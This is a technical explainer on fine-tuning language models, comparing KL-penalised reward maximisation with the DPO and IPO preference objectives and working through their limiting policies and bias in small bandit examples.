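# Optimising a reward model directly or through the preferences it induces: the bias of preference-based objectives

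## What is the difference between optimising a reward and optimising the preferences it induces?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a number, the reward, that is higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to fine-tune language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred one a higher reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

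A direct alignment method trains the language model on the compared pairs themselves, with a supervised loss and no separate reinforcement learning stage. The two that matter most for what follows are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2023).

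Both methods grew out of work on human comparisons, but comparisons can also come from a reward model, which scores both responses to determine the winner. Someone with a reward model and a set of paired responses can therefore train on the scores themselves, or use the scores only to pick the winner of each pair and train on those preferences.

Researchers do optimise the preferences that a reward model induces. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained a reward-ranking model on human comparisons, used it to label freshly sampled pairs, and then fitted a language model to those labels. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, formed all six pairs per opening, and labelled the continuation with the higher sentiment classifier score in each pair as preferred.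 Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, used a reward model to relabel summary pairs that people had already ranked. In all three cases, a model's output indicated how much better one response was than the other, but the direct alignment loss used only which response was preferred.

### The objective and its optimum

The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to the prompt. The notation omits the prompt because everything below holds for each prompt separately. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$.

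Maximising the average reward alone is a bad idea. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy by that standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and that it would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. There is a second worry, which is that a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The standard remedy for both is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

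$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ shifts weight onto responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward a given departure from the reference policy must earn to be worthwhile. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull towards the reference. (Readers who go to the sources should watch the notation, because Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for this coefficient and other authors work with its inverse.)

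This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So let $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

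$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$, the reward optimum, is the unique maximiser. Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this result for an agent's whole trajectory, where the reward is for a sequence of states instead of one response.

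The last equation also yields a way to measure failure. Define the regret of a policy as how far it falls short of the best attainable value, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$. Since $J(\pi^*)=\beta\log Z$,

$$\text{regret}(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Kang (2026) states this identity explicitly in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. The divergence in it is between the policy and $\pi^*$, not between the policy and the reference policy, so a policy can be very close to the reference and still have large regret.

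Suppose two responses have rewards 2.5 and 2, the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{0.5/0.5}=e$, so it gives that response 73% of the time and reaches $J\approx 2.310$. Keeping the reference policy gives $J=2.25$, a regret of 0.060. Always giving the better response earns the maximum reward of 2.5, but the penalty of $0.5\log 2$ reduces $J$ to 2.153, a regret of 0.157. A policy that follows only the correct ranking of the two responses therefore does worse on this objective than the untrained reference policy.

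The amount by which one response beats another therefore matters. Write $h_\pi(y,y')$ for how far a policy has shifted the log-odds between two responses, compared with the reference:

$$h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

For the reward optimum, this log-ratio gap equals $(R(y)-R(y'))/\beta$. Doubling a reward difference therefore doubles the gap, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged because the constant cancels.

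### Turning scores into labels

The standard bridge from rewards to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. According to it, response $y$ beats response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each item a hidden strength $e^{R}$ and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Developers commonly use the same formula to train the reward model, picking the scores that make the recorded human choices most likely, so a reward difference from such a model can already be read as the log-odds of winning.

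There are two ways to turn the scores of a pair into a label. With sampled labels, the winner is drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the lower-reward response sometimes wins. Hard labels always mark the higher-reward response as the winner.

For the pair with rewards 2.5 and 2, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. If we sample a thousand labels for this pair, roughly 622 will favour the better response and 378 the worse one. We can recover the original reward difference from these counts, since $\log(622/378)$ is about 0.5. We can't recover the absolute level of the rewards, because rewards of 102.5 and 102 would produce the same counts, but $\pi^*$ does not depend on that level. Enough sampled labels therefore preserve everything about this pair that is needed to find the reward optimum. A single label is poor evidence because it favours the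 worse response 38% of the time.

Hard labels give the better response all thousand wins, and would do the same if the rewards were 2.5 and −10. They record which response has the higher reward but not how much higher it is, and adding more labels on the same pair cannot recover the size of the difference.

Hard labels are nevertheless common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, not policies. They had tried sampling the labels but found the results noisier. They also noted that hard labels are miscalibrated because they leave out the gold model's confidence, and they rescaled their trained models afterwards to correct for this. The film-review experiment of Rafailov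 and colleagues used hard labels too, while Azar and colleagues assume sampled labels in their theory, where the randomness comes from which person judges.

Sampled and hard labels are points on one scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who choose correctly with probability $\sigma(c\,\Delta R)$, where $\Delta R$ is the reward difference and $c$ is the annotation quality (the paper writes it as β, but it is not the KL coefficient). The labels are pure noise at $c=0$, match the sampled labels above at $c=1$, and approach hard labels as $c$ goes to infinity.

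### What DPO and IPO fit

Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by running the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. If the reward difference between two responses equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy, then the Bradley–Terry probability can be written with no reward in it at all. Replace the optimal policy by the one in training, write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, and maximise the likelihood of the recorded winners:

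$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The average is over the pairs in the data. This is a logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues observe, and it fits win frequencies. The policy also serves as a reward model whose score for a response is $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and training adjusts these implicit scores until the win rates they predict match those in the labels. For a pair whose better response wins 62% of the time, the best fit is an implicit score difference of 0.5.

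IPO works on the same log-ratio gap with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

Here the loss for every label is smallest when the policy has shifted the log-odds towards the winning response by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 1 when $\beta=0.5$. If the same pair occurs again with the opposite winner, the target has the same size but the opposite sign, and the policy settles on a compromise. Azar and colleagues chose a fixed, finite target so that regularisation towards the reference policy would remain effective even when one response wins every time.

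At the reward optimum $\pi^*$, the gap is the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so it equals IPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$ only if the winner's reward is exactly half a point above the loser's. Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that their own reward-based loss has the same gradient as IPO when every winner gets a reward of ¼ and every loser −¼. The example pair, with rewards of 2.5 and 2, happens to differ by one half. A pair with rewards of 2 and 1 does not, but with a single label per pair, IPO sets the same target for both.

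### Why people train on preferences anyway

The main reason to discard the scores, even when they are available and carry more information than preferences, is that $J$ is hard to optimise directly. It is an average over responses from the policy in training, which changes with every update. Text is also discrete, so ordinary differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning tools for this job, avoid the differentiation problem, but they still need the model to write new responses throughout training, which is slow. Stored responses can be reused if each is weighted by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\mu$, the data distribution, is the distribution they came from. Flet-Berliac and colleagues explain that this seldom works well because the weights can become enormous once the policy has moved away from $\mu$, which makes training unstable,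 and because $\mu(y)$ is unknown for text that people wrote.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the common algorithm for RLHF, limits the size of the weights but still needs a steady supply of fresh text. It also needs memory for the four models that Liu and colleagues count in the training process: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates expected reward.

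DPO and IPO avoid nearly all of this. The pairs are fixed before training starts, the loss is an average over a dataset as in ordinary supervised learning, and the model generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes DPO's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training. Early results added to that appeal, with DPO reaching higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence in the film-review experiment, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. That experiment compares the policies the two algorithms produced in practice from a finite set of pairs, so it does not establish whether the DPO loss and $J$ have the same optimum.

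When the comparisons come from people, another reason to optimise preferences is that no scores exist until somebody fits a reward model. That reason no longer applies once a reward model is available, and people would then use preferences mostly because doing so takes less compute and is more convenient.

### The question in exact form

With a real language model, it is hard to tell a biased objective from a training run that went badly, because nobody can list all the possible responses and compute $\pi^*$. A small bandit with known rewards avoids this problem. A bandit is a single choice among options, called arms, where one choice does not affect the next. A language model answering one prompt is formally a bandit too, if each complete response counts as an arm, but it has far too many arms to enumerate. Flet-Berliac and colleagues use three arms with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, so $\pi^*$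 takes one line of arithmetic. The pair in the examples above is the top two arms.

We hold the rewards, the reference policy, $\beta$ and the data distribution $\mu$ fixed, and assume that $\mu$ gives every response some probability. We draw pairs from $\mu$, label them from the rewards, either by sampling or by the hard rule, and let the number of labelled pairs grow without limit. We also assume that the policy can represent any distribution over the responses and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. These assumptions rule out errors from small samples and poor optimisation, but a preference objective can still reach a policy other than $\pi^*$. We call the difference between the two policies under these conditions the objective's preference bias. Whether this bias is zero may depend on the loss and the labels.

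## Which policy does each objective converge to when data are unlimited?

When labels are sampled from a Bradley–Terry model, DPO has no preference bias but IPO does. Both results follow from the paper in which Azar and colleagues introduced IPO. They defined a general objective containing a free function and showed that different choices of this function give reward maximisation, DPO and IPO. Each choice has a closed-form solution, so we can compare the limiting policies without training any models.

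### One objective with a free function

Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that $y$ wins a comparison with $y'$, whatever process produces the labels. Azar and colleagues take a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ from probabilities to real numbers and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They call this Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. It compares a response sampled from the policy with one sampled from the data distribution $\mu$, and $\Psi$ determines how much value the objective assigns to a given probability that the policy's response is preferred.

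Solving it takes no new work. Average over the opponents first, and write

$$g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big].$$

The objective is then the average of $g$ under the policy minus the KL penalty, which is $J$ with $g$ in place of $R$. The derivation of the reward optimum goes through unchanged, and the maximiser is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}.$$

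So the limiting policy depends on $\Psi$ only through $g$, and it equals $\pi^*$ exactly when $g$ and $R$ differ by a constant.

### The log-odds give back the reward

Take $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds, which is the inverse of the logistic function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, then $p(y\succ y')=\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$, and applying $\Psi$ leaves just $R(y)-R(y')$. Averaging over opponents gives

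$$g(y)=R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[R(y')].$$

The second term is the same for every $y$, so it cancels when we normalise. The policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, which is the reward optimum and does not depend on $\mu$.

DPO also converges to $\pi^*$. Its loss fits win frequencies, so on a single pair the best log-ratio gap $h_\pi$ satisfies $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)=p(y\succ y')$, which under Bradley–Terry means $\beta h_\pi=R(y)-R(y')$. A policy can't set the gaps for all pairs independently, since the gap from $a$ to $c$ must be the sum of the gaps from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$. Reward differences add up in the same way, so $\pi^*$ attains the minimum on every pair at once. This is Proposition 1 of Azar and colleagues, which states that ΨPO with the log-odds, KL-penalised reward maximisation and DPO all have the same optimal policy when the Bradley–Terry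 model holds.

The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a real language model cannot do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) drop this assumption in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. DPO then finds, among the rewards that the model can express, the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first. The second response, which is the best, becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited labels sampled exactly from the Bradley–Terry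 model. Maximising $J$ over the same one-parameter family could not give a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is in the family and has zero penalty.

### The identity gives the preference score

The log-odds give tiny improvements near certainty as much weight as large improvements elsewhere, which Azar and colleagues considered undesirable. For example, raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 95% to 98%. A response that always wins has infinite log-odds, which no KL penalty can offset. They therefore looked for a bounded $\Psi$ and chose the simplest, $\Psi(q)=q$, which makes ΨPO into IPO.

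The function $g$ then becomes

$$p(y\succ\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big],$$

the preference score, which is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. IPO maximises the average preference score of the policy's responses minus the KL penalty. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe it as a game in which the policy plays against a fixed opponent, $\mu$, with win probabilities as payoffs. Its optimum is

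$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}.$$

The IPO optimum differs from $\pi^*$ because its exponent contains a win probability where $\pi^*$ has a reward. The earlier pair with rewards 2.5 and 2 shows the difference when $\beta=0.5$ and both $\mu$ and the reference policy give each response half the time. The better response is compared with itself half the time and wins half of those comparisons. It wins 62% of the others, so its preference score is 0.561, and the worse response scores 0.439. Dividing the difference in scores by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio gap of 0.245. Even with unlimited data, the IPO optimum therefore gives the better response 56% of the time, whereas the reward optimum gives it 73% of the time.

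Azar and colleagues treat the preference score as the quantity to maximise, and never claimed that their objective should maximise $R$. They note that ordinary RLHF could reach the same policy by using $p(y\succ\mu)$ as the reward. Their objective is therefore biased only if the goal is to maximise $R$.

### From single labels to preference scores

The loss that IPO actually minimises, $(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, uses one label and a constant instead of a preference score. Proposition 3 explains why its minimiser is nevertheless $\pi_{\text{IPO}}$.

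Start with a loss that clearly has the right minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\Big(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

This loss is zero at the IPO optimum, but computing it requires the scores. Azar and colleagues replace the difference of scores with $I(y,y')$, which is 1 if $y$ won the comparison and 0 if it lost. The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs, because on a given pair the average of $I$ is $p(y\succ y')$, not a difference of scores.

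To see this, expand both squares. They share the term $h_\pi^2$, and the terms without $h_\pi$ don't depend on the policy, so only the cross terms matter. Write $u(y)=\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, so that $h_\pi(y,y')=u(y)-u(y')$. In the average of $h_\pi\cdot I$, the term $u(y)$ comes with the probability that $y$ wins, $p(y\succ\mu)$. The term $-u(y')$ comes with the probability that $y'$ loses, $1-p(y'\succ\mu)$. Since $y$ and $y'$ have the same distribution, the total is

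$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(2p(y\succ\mu)-1)\,u(y)\big].$$

The cross term with the difference of scores gives the same expression because the average preference score under $\mu$ is always one half. The two losses therefore differ by a constant.

One step is left. Every label can enter the loss twice, once as "the winner beat the loser" with $I=1$ and once as "the loser did not beat the winner" with $I=0$. Averaging the two terms gives

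$$\tfrac12\Big(h_\pi-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\tfrac12h_\pi^2=\Big(h_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

with $h_\pi$ taken from winner to loser. This is the usual IPO loss.

A small example shows the averaging. Take three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, drawn equally often, and let $\beta=0.5$. Fitting each pair alone would give a log-ratio gap of $(p(y\succ y')-\frac12)/\beta$, which is 0.245 for $a$ and $b$, 0.462 for $b$ and $c$, and 0.635 for $a$ and $c$. No policy can match all three, because the first two gaps must add up to the third, and 0.245 and 0.462 add up to 0.707. The least-squares fit gives gaps of 0.221, 0.438 and 0.659, which are exactly the differences in preference score divided by $\beta$.

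The minimum is unique only if $\mu$ can produce every response that the reference policy can. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses where $\mu$ produces only two of them. The loss then fixes only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so the policy can put any amount of probability on the third.

### What survives the change of objective

Under Bradley–Terry, the preference score is

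$$p(y\succ\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))\big].$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, a higher reward raises every term in this average, so preference score and reward rank the responses to a prompt in the same order, whatever $\mu$ is. IPO multiplies the reference policy's probability of the highest-reward response by the largest factor, that of the second-highest by the next largest, and so on. As $\beta$ goes to zero, both $\pi_{\text{IPO}}$ and $\pi^*$ put all their weight on the highest-reward response, and as $\beta$ grows, both return to the reference policy. The two policies differ at the intermediate values of $\beta$ that people use in training.

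This order holds only among responses to the same prompt. A mediocre answer can have a high preference score if $\mu$ mostly produces bad answers to that prompt, and an excellent answer can score near one half if all the answers it is compared with are excellent too. This doesn't affect the ranking the policy learns, which depends only on differences within a prompt.

Preference scores do not preserve the relative sizes of reward gaps. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than ¼, so two responses' preference scores differ by at most a quarter of the difference in their rewards, and by much less when that difference is large. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 1 and 0, and $\mu$ draws them equally often. Their preference scores are 0.833, 0.410 and 0.256. The top reward gap is nine times the bottom one, but the top score gap is only 2.7 times the bottom one. With $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform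 reference policy, the reward optimum makes the first response $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as probable as the second, while the IPO optimum makes it only 2.3 times as probable. Raising the top reward from 10 to 100 would increase that response's preference score by less than 0.0001.

Even the order can be wrong if the win probabilities don't come from a reward. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO preserves order under every $\mu$ if preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that when $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this, and so do those of the Thurstone model, which uses Gaussian noise. They also prove that order can fail for preferences that are merely transitive. Suppose $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ 51% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 99% of the time.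 With equal sampling, $b$ scores 0.66 and $a$ only 0.51, so IPO favours $b$ although $a$ beats both of the others. This can't happen if the win probabilities are an increasing function of differences in a single reward, because $a$ would then have to beat $c$ more often than $b$ does.

### When the labels follow another link function

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying observe that methods like DPO assume a known link function, which turns a reward difference into a win probability. Someone who samples labels from their own reward model using the logistic link knows that this assumption holds. They can no longer be sure if somebody has rescaled the scores, or if the labels come from people or a different model.

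A change of scale is the mild case. Suppose $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $\sigma((R(y)-R(y'))/T)$, where a larger $T$ means noisier labels. These are still Bradley–Terry preferences, but for the reward $R/T$. DPO fits $\beta h_\pi=(R(y)-R(y'))/T$, so

$$h_\pi(y,y')=\frac{R(y)-R(y')}{\beta T},$$

and this is the log-ratio gap of the reward optimum for the KL coefficient $\beta T$. With $T=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, DPO converges to the policy that reward maximisation would reach with a coefficient of 1, and gives the better response of our pair 62% of the time instead of 73%.

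*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate the scale of an unknown link from the KL coefficient. It instead fixes how far the policy may diverge from the reference, which then determines the coefficient. A developer who already tunes $\beta$ until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence would therefore get the same policy whatever the value of $T$.

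Other links distort the reward as well as rescaling it. With two responses, the reward difference implied by DPO is the log-odds of the true win probability. Under a Gaussian link, reward differences of 1 and 3 produce win rates of 84.1% and 99.87%. The log-odds of these are 1.67 and 6.61, so DPO's implied difference is about four times as large in the second case, instead of three. The stretching is stronger under a linear link. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the win probability is $\frac12$ plus a twentieth of the reward difference, then differences of 1 and 9 produce log-odds of 0.20 and 2.94, a ratio of about 15 instead of 9.

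IPO, by contrast, is exact under that linear link. The preference score is then $\frac12$ plus a twentieth of the amount by which $R(y)$ exceeds the average reward under $\mu$, so the IPO optimum is the reward optimum for the coefficient $20\beta$. In general, ΨPO recovers the reward whenever $\Psi$ inverts the link. The log-odds function inverts a logistic link, and the identity inverts a linear link up to scale. IPO's bias on Bradley–Terry labels therefore also comes from a link mismatch, because the identity does not invert the logistic link.

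### What DPO fits when Bradley–Terry fails

With three or more responses and a wrong link, the log-odds usually don't add up along a chain, so DPO can't match every pair. Let $\hat R$ be the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the comparisons, which an unrestricted reward model would learn from them with the standard logistic loss. By Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues, DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}$ whatever the true preferences are.

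The proof is by substitution. For any reward function $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$, the DPO loss of $\pi_r$ equals the Bradley–Terry loss of $r$. Every policy with the same support as the reference is $\pi_r$ for some $r$, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss is optimal for the reward with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. The proposition requires a finite best fit, which doesn't exist if, for example, one response wins all its comparisons.

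Proposition 4 shows that, with unlimited data, DPO gives the same policy as training a reward model on the same comparisons and maximising its output under the KL penalty. It does not show that $\hat R$ is the reward that generated the comparisons. If $R$ generated them through a Gaussian link, $\hat R$ is a distorted version of $R$, and both DPO and two-stage RLHF inherit the distortion. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* without using the substitution. They conclude that DPO can at best be expected to match the optimal softmax policy if Bradley–Terry holds, and a weaker benchmark otherwise.

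Chen and colleagues derive a condition that makes $\hat R$ more concrete. For every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(\hat R(y)-\hat R(y')\big)\big]=p(y\succ\mu).$$

The fitted model reproduces each response's preference score, though not necessarily the preference probability for each pair. For a given $\mu$, DPO and IPO therefore both depend on the comparisons only through the preference scores. IPO puts the scores directly in the exponent, while DPO first converts them into the Bradley–Terry rewards that would have produced them. If three responses are preferred to one another in a cycle by equal margins and $\mu$ draws them equally often, all three score one half, $\hat R$ is constant, and both methods return the reference policy.

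The left-hand side of the condition increases with $\hat R(y)$, so DPO and IPO must also rank the responses identically. In an experiment by Azar and colleagues, however, the two methods favoured different responses at $\beta=0.1$ when trained on four responses with partly circular preferences and a uniform reference policy. That can't happen at the exact optimum if the data are unlimited and both members of each pair are drawn independently from the same $\mu$. The disagreement must therefore come from finite data, the choice of pairs or incomplete training, so it is not evidence about where the two objectives converge.

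The practical effect of a wrong link is less clear. Kallus simulated a problem with ten possible actions and known rewards, and generated labels through a mixture of two shifted logistic curves. The link is logistic when there is no shift and nearly flat for small reward differences when the shift is large. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus measured average reward at a fixed KL divergence, which removes any error of scale. DPO did well with the logistic link and got worse as the shift grew. A flatter link also makes labels noisier, but a method that estimated the link from the data declined only slightly, so most of DPO's decline seems to come from the mismatch. A run with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and labels generated from a reward model's scores showed the same pattern, but it had only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively.

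*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected shortfall in reward into a part due to the wrong model and parts due to sampling error. Collecting more labels shrinks the sampling parts but not the part due to the wrong model, which the paper's variance-reduction method doesn't reduce either.

The labels can still contain the information needed to avoid the distortion. Kallus proves that with at least three responses and sufficiently varied comparisons, the rewards are recoverable up to scale even when the link is unknown. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ as often as $b$ beats $c$. Then the two reward gaps are equal, and the rate at which $a$ beats $c$ gives the link's value at twice that gap. DPO doesn't use this information because it fixes the link in advance. Zhang and Ying instead use only the sign of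 a difference in average reward, which any increasing, symmetric link preserves. Their algorithm perturbs the policy, collects comparisons between the old and new versions, and steps in the direction the majority prefers.

The table lists the limiting policies up to normalisation, assuming unlimited data, a $\mu$ that covers every response, and a policy that can represent any distribution.

| Method | Conditions on the labels | Limiting policy |
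|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised reward maximisation | None, since it uses the scores | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward optimum $\pi^*$ |
| DPO | Sampled with probability $\sigma(\Delta R)$ | $\pi^*$ |
| DPO | Sampled with probability $\sigma(\Delta R/T)$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/(\beta T)}$, the reward optimum for coefficient $\beta T$ |
| DPO | Any preferences with a finite Bradley–Terry fit $\hat R$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}$ |
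| IPO | Any preferences | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$ |
| IPO | Sampled with probability $\frac12+\Delta R/(2M)$, where no reward difference exceeds $M$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/(2M\beta)}$, the reward optimum for coefficient $2M\beta$ |

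## How is the bias measured in a bandit, and how much of it is only a wrong KL coefficient?

Flet-Berliac and colleagues measured IPO's preference bias in a three-armed bandit. IPO ended well short of the reward optimum, and they concluded that it is better to optimise a reward than the preferences derived from it. The bandit is small enough to calculate where IPO should end up, and almost all of the shortfall disappears if IPO trains with a smaller KL coefficient. A smaller coefficient doesn't work for every problem, and an example with two prompts shows why.

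### The experiment

The arms $a$, $b$ and $c$ have rewards 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta=0.5$. The data are 10,000 pairs of arms. One arm in each pair comes from the distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the other from (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), so the worst arm, $c$, makes up 80% of the data.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues compared four training methods on these pairs. Their own method, Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), trains on the difference in reward between the two arms of a pair. Two others apply the ordinary policy-gradient update to the stored pairs as if the current policy had produced them. One of these subtracts the policy's average reward from each reward (a value baseline), and the other does not. The fourth, IPO, uses only which arm won, with the winner sampled according to the Bradley–Terry probability. They did not test DPO.

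Each method ran for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 512, or about 2,000 updates. Performance was measured by the regret, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$.

CoPG reached zero regret. IPO levelled off at a biased policy, and so did policy gradient with the value baseline, even though the baseline was exact rather than estimated. Policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than the uniform policy it started from. All three rewards are positive, so its early updates mainly raise the probability of $c$, which makes up most of the data.

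This regret differs from the usual bandit regret, which counts only the reward lost by not choosing the best arm. A policy that always chooses $a$ has no regret in the usual sense but a regret of 0.175 under $J$. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also defines regret by the penalised objective, and sums a learner's shortfall over $T$ rounds of picking arms. The total grows only as a power of $\log T$ when regularisation is strong, and roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as in ordinary bandits, when it is weak. The KL coefficient therefore affects both which policy is optimal and how hard that policy is to learn.

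### Where IPO should end up

The paper plots the regret curves but does not give their final values, so the numbers below are our own calculations unless we cite a source.

The reward optimum weights the arms by $e^5$, $e^4$ and $e^2$, which gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 and $J(\pi^*)=2.125$. The uniform policy has $J=1.833$, so training starts with a regret of 0.292.

For each pair of arms, IPO has the same target as in the earlier example with equal sampling, a log-ratio gap of $(p(y\succ y')-\frac12)/\beta$. It fits these targets by least squares, weighting each one by how often the pair occurs. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two sampling distributions. The weight of a pair is then

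$$w(y,y')=\mu_1(y)\,\mu_2(y')+\mu_1(y')\,\mu_2(y),$$

because either arm can come from either distribution. In 64.5% of the pairs both arms are the same. The log-ratio gap is then zero whatever the policy, so these pairs have no effect on training.

| Pair | Share of data | IPO's target | Gap at IPO's limit | Gap at the reward optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.5% | 0.245 | 0.184 | 1 |
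| $b$ and $c$ | 21.5% | 0.462 | 0.458 | 2 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 12.5% | 0.635 | 0.642 | 3 |

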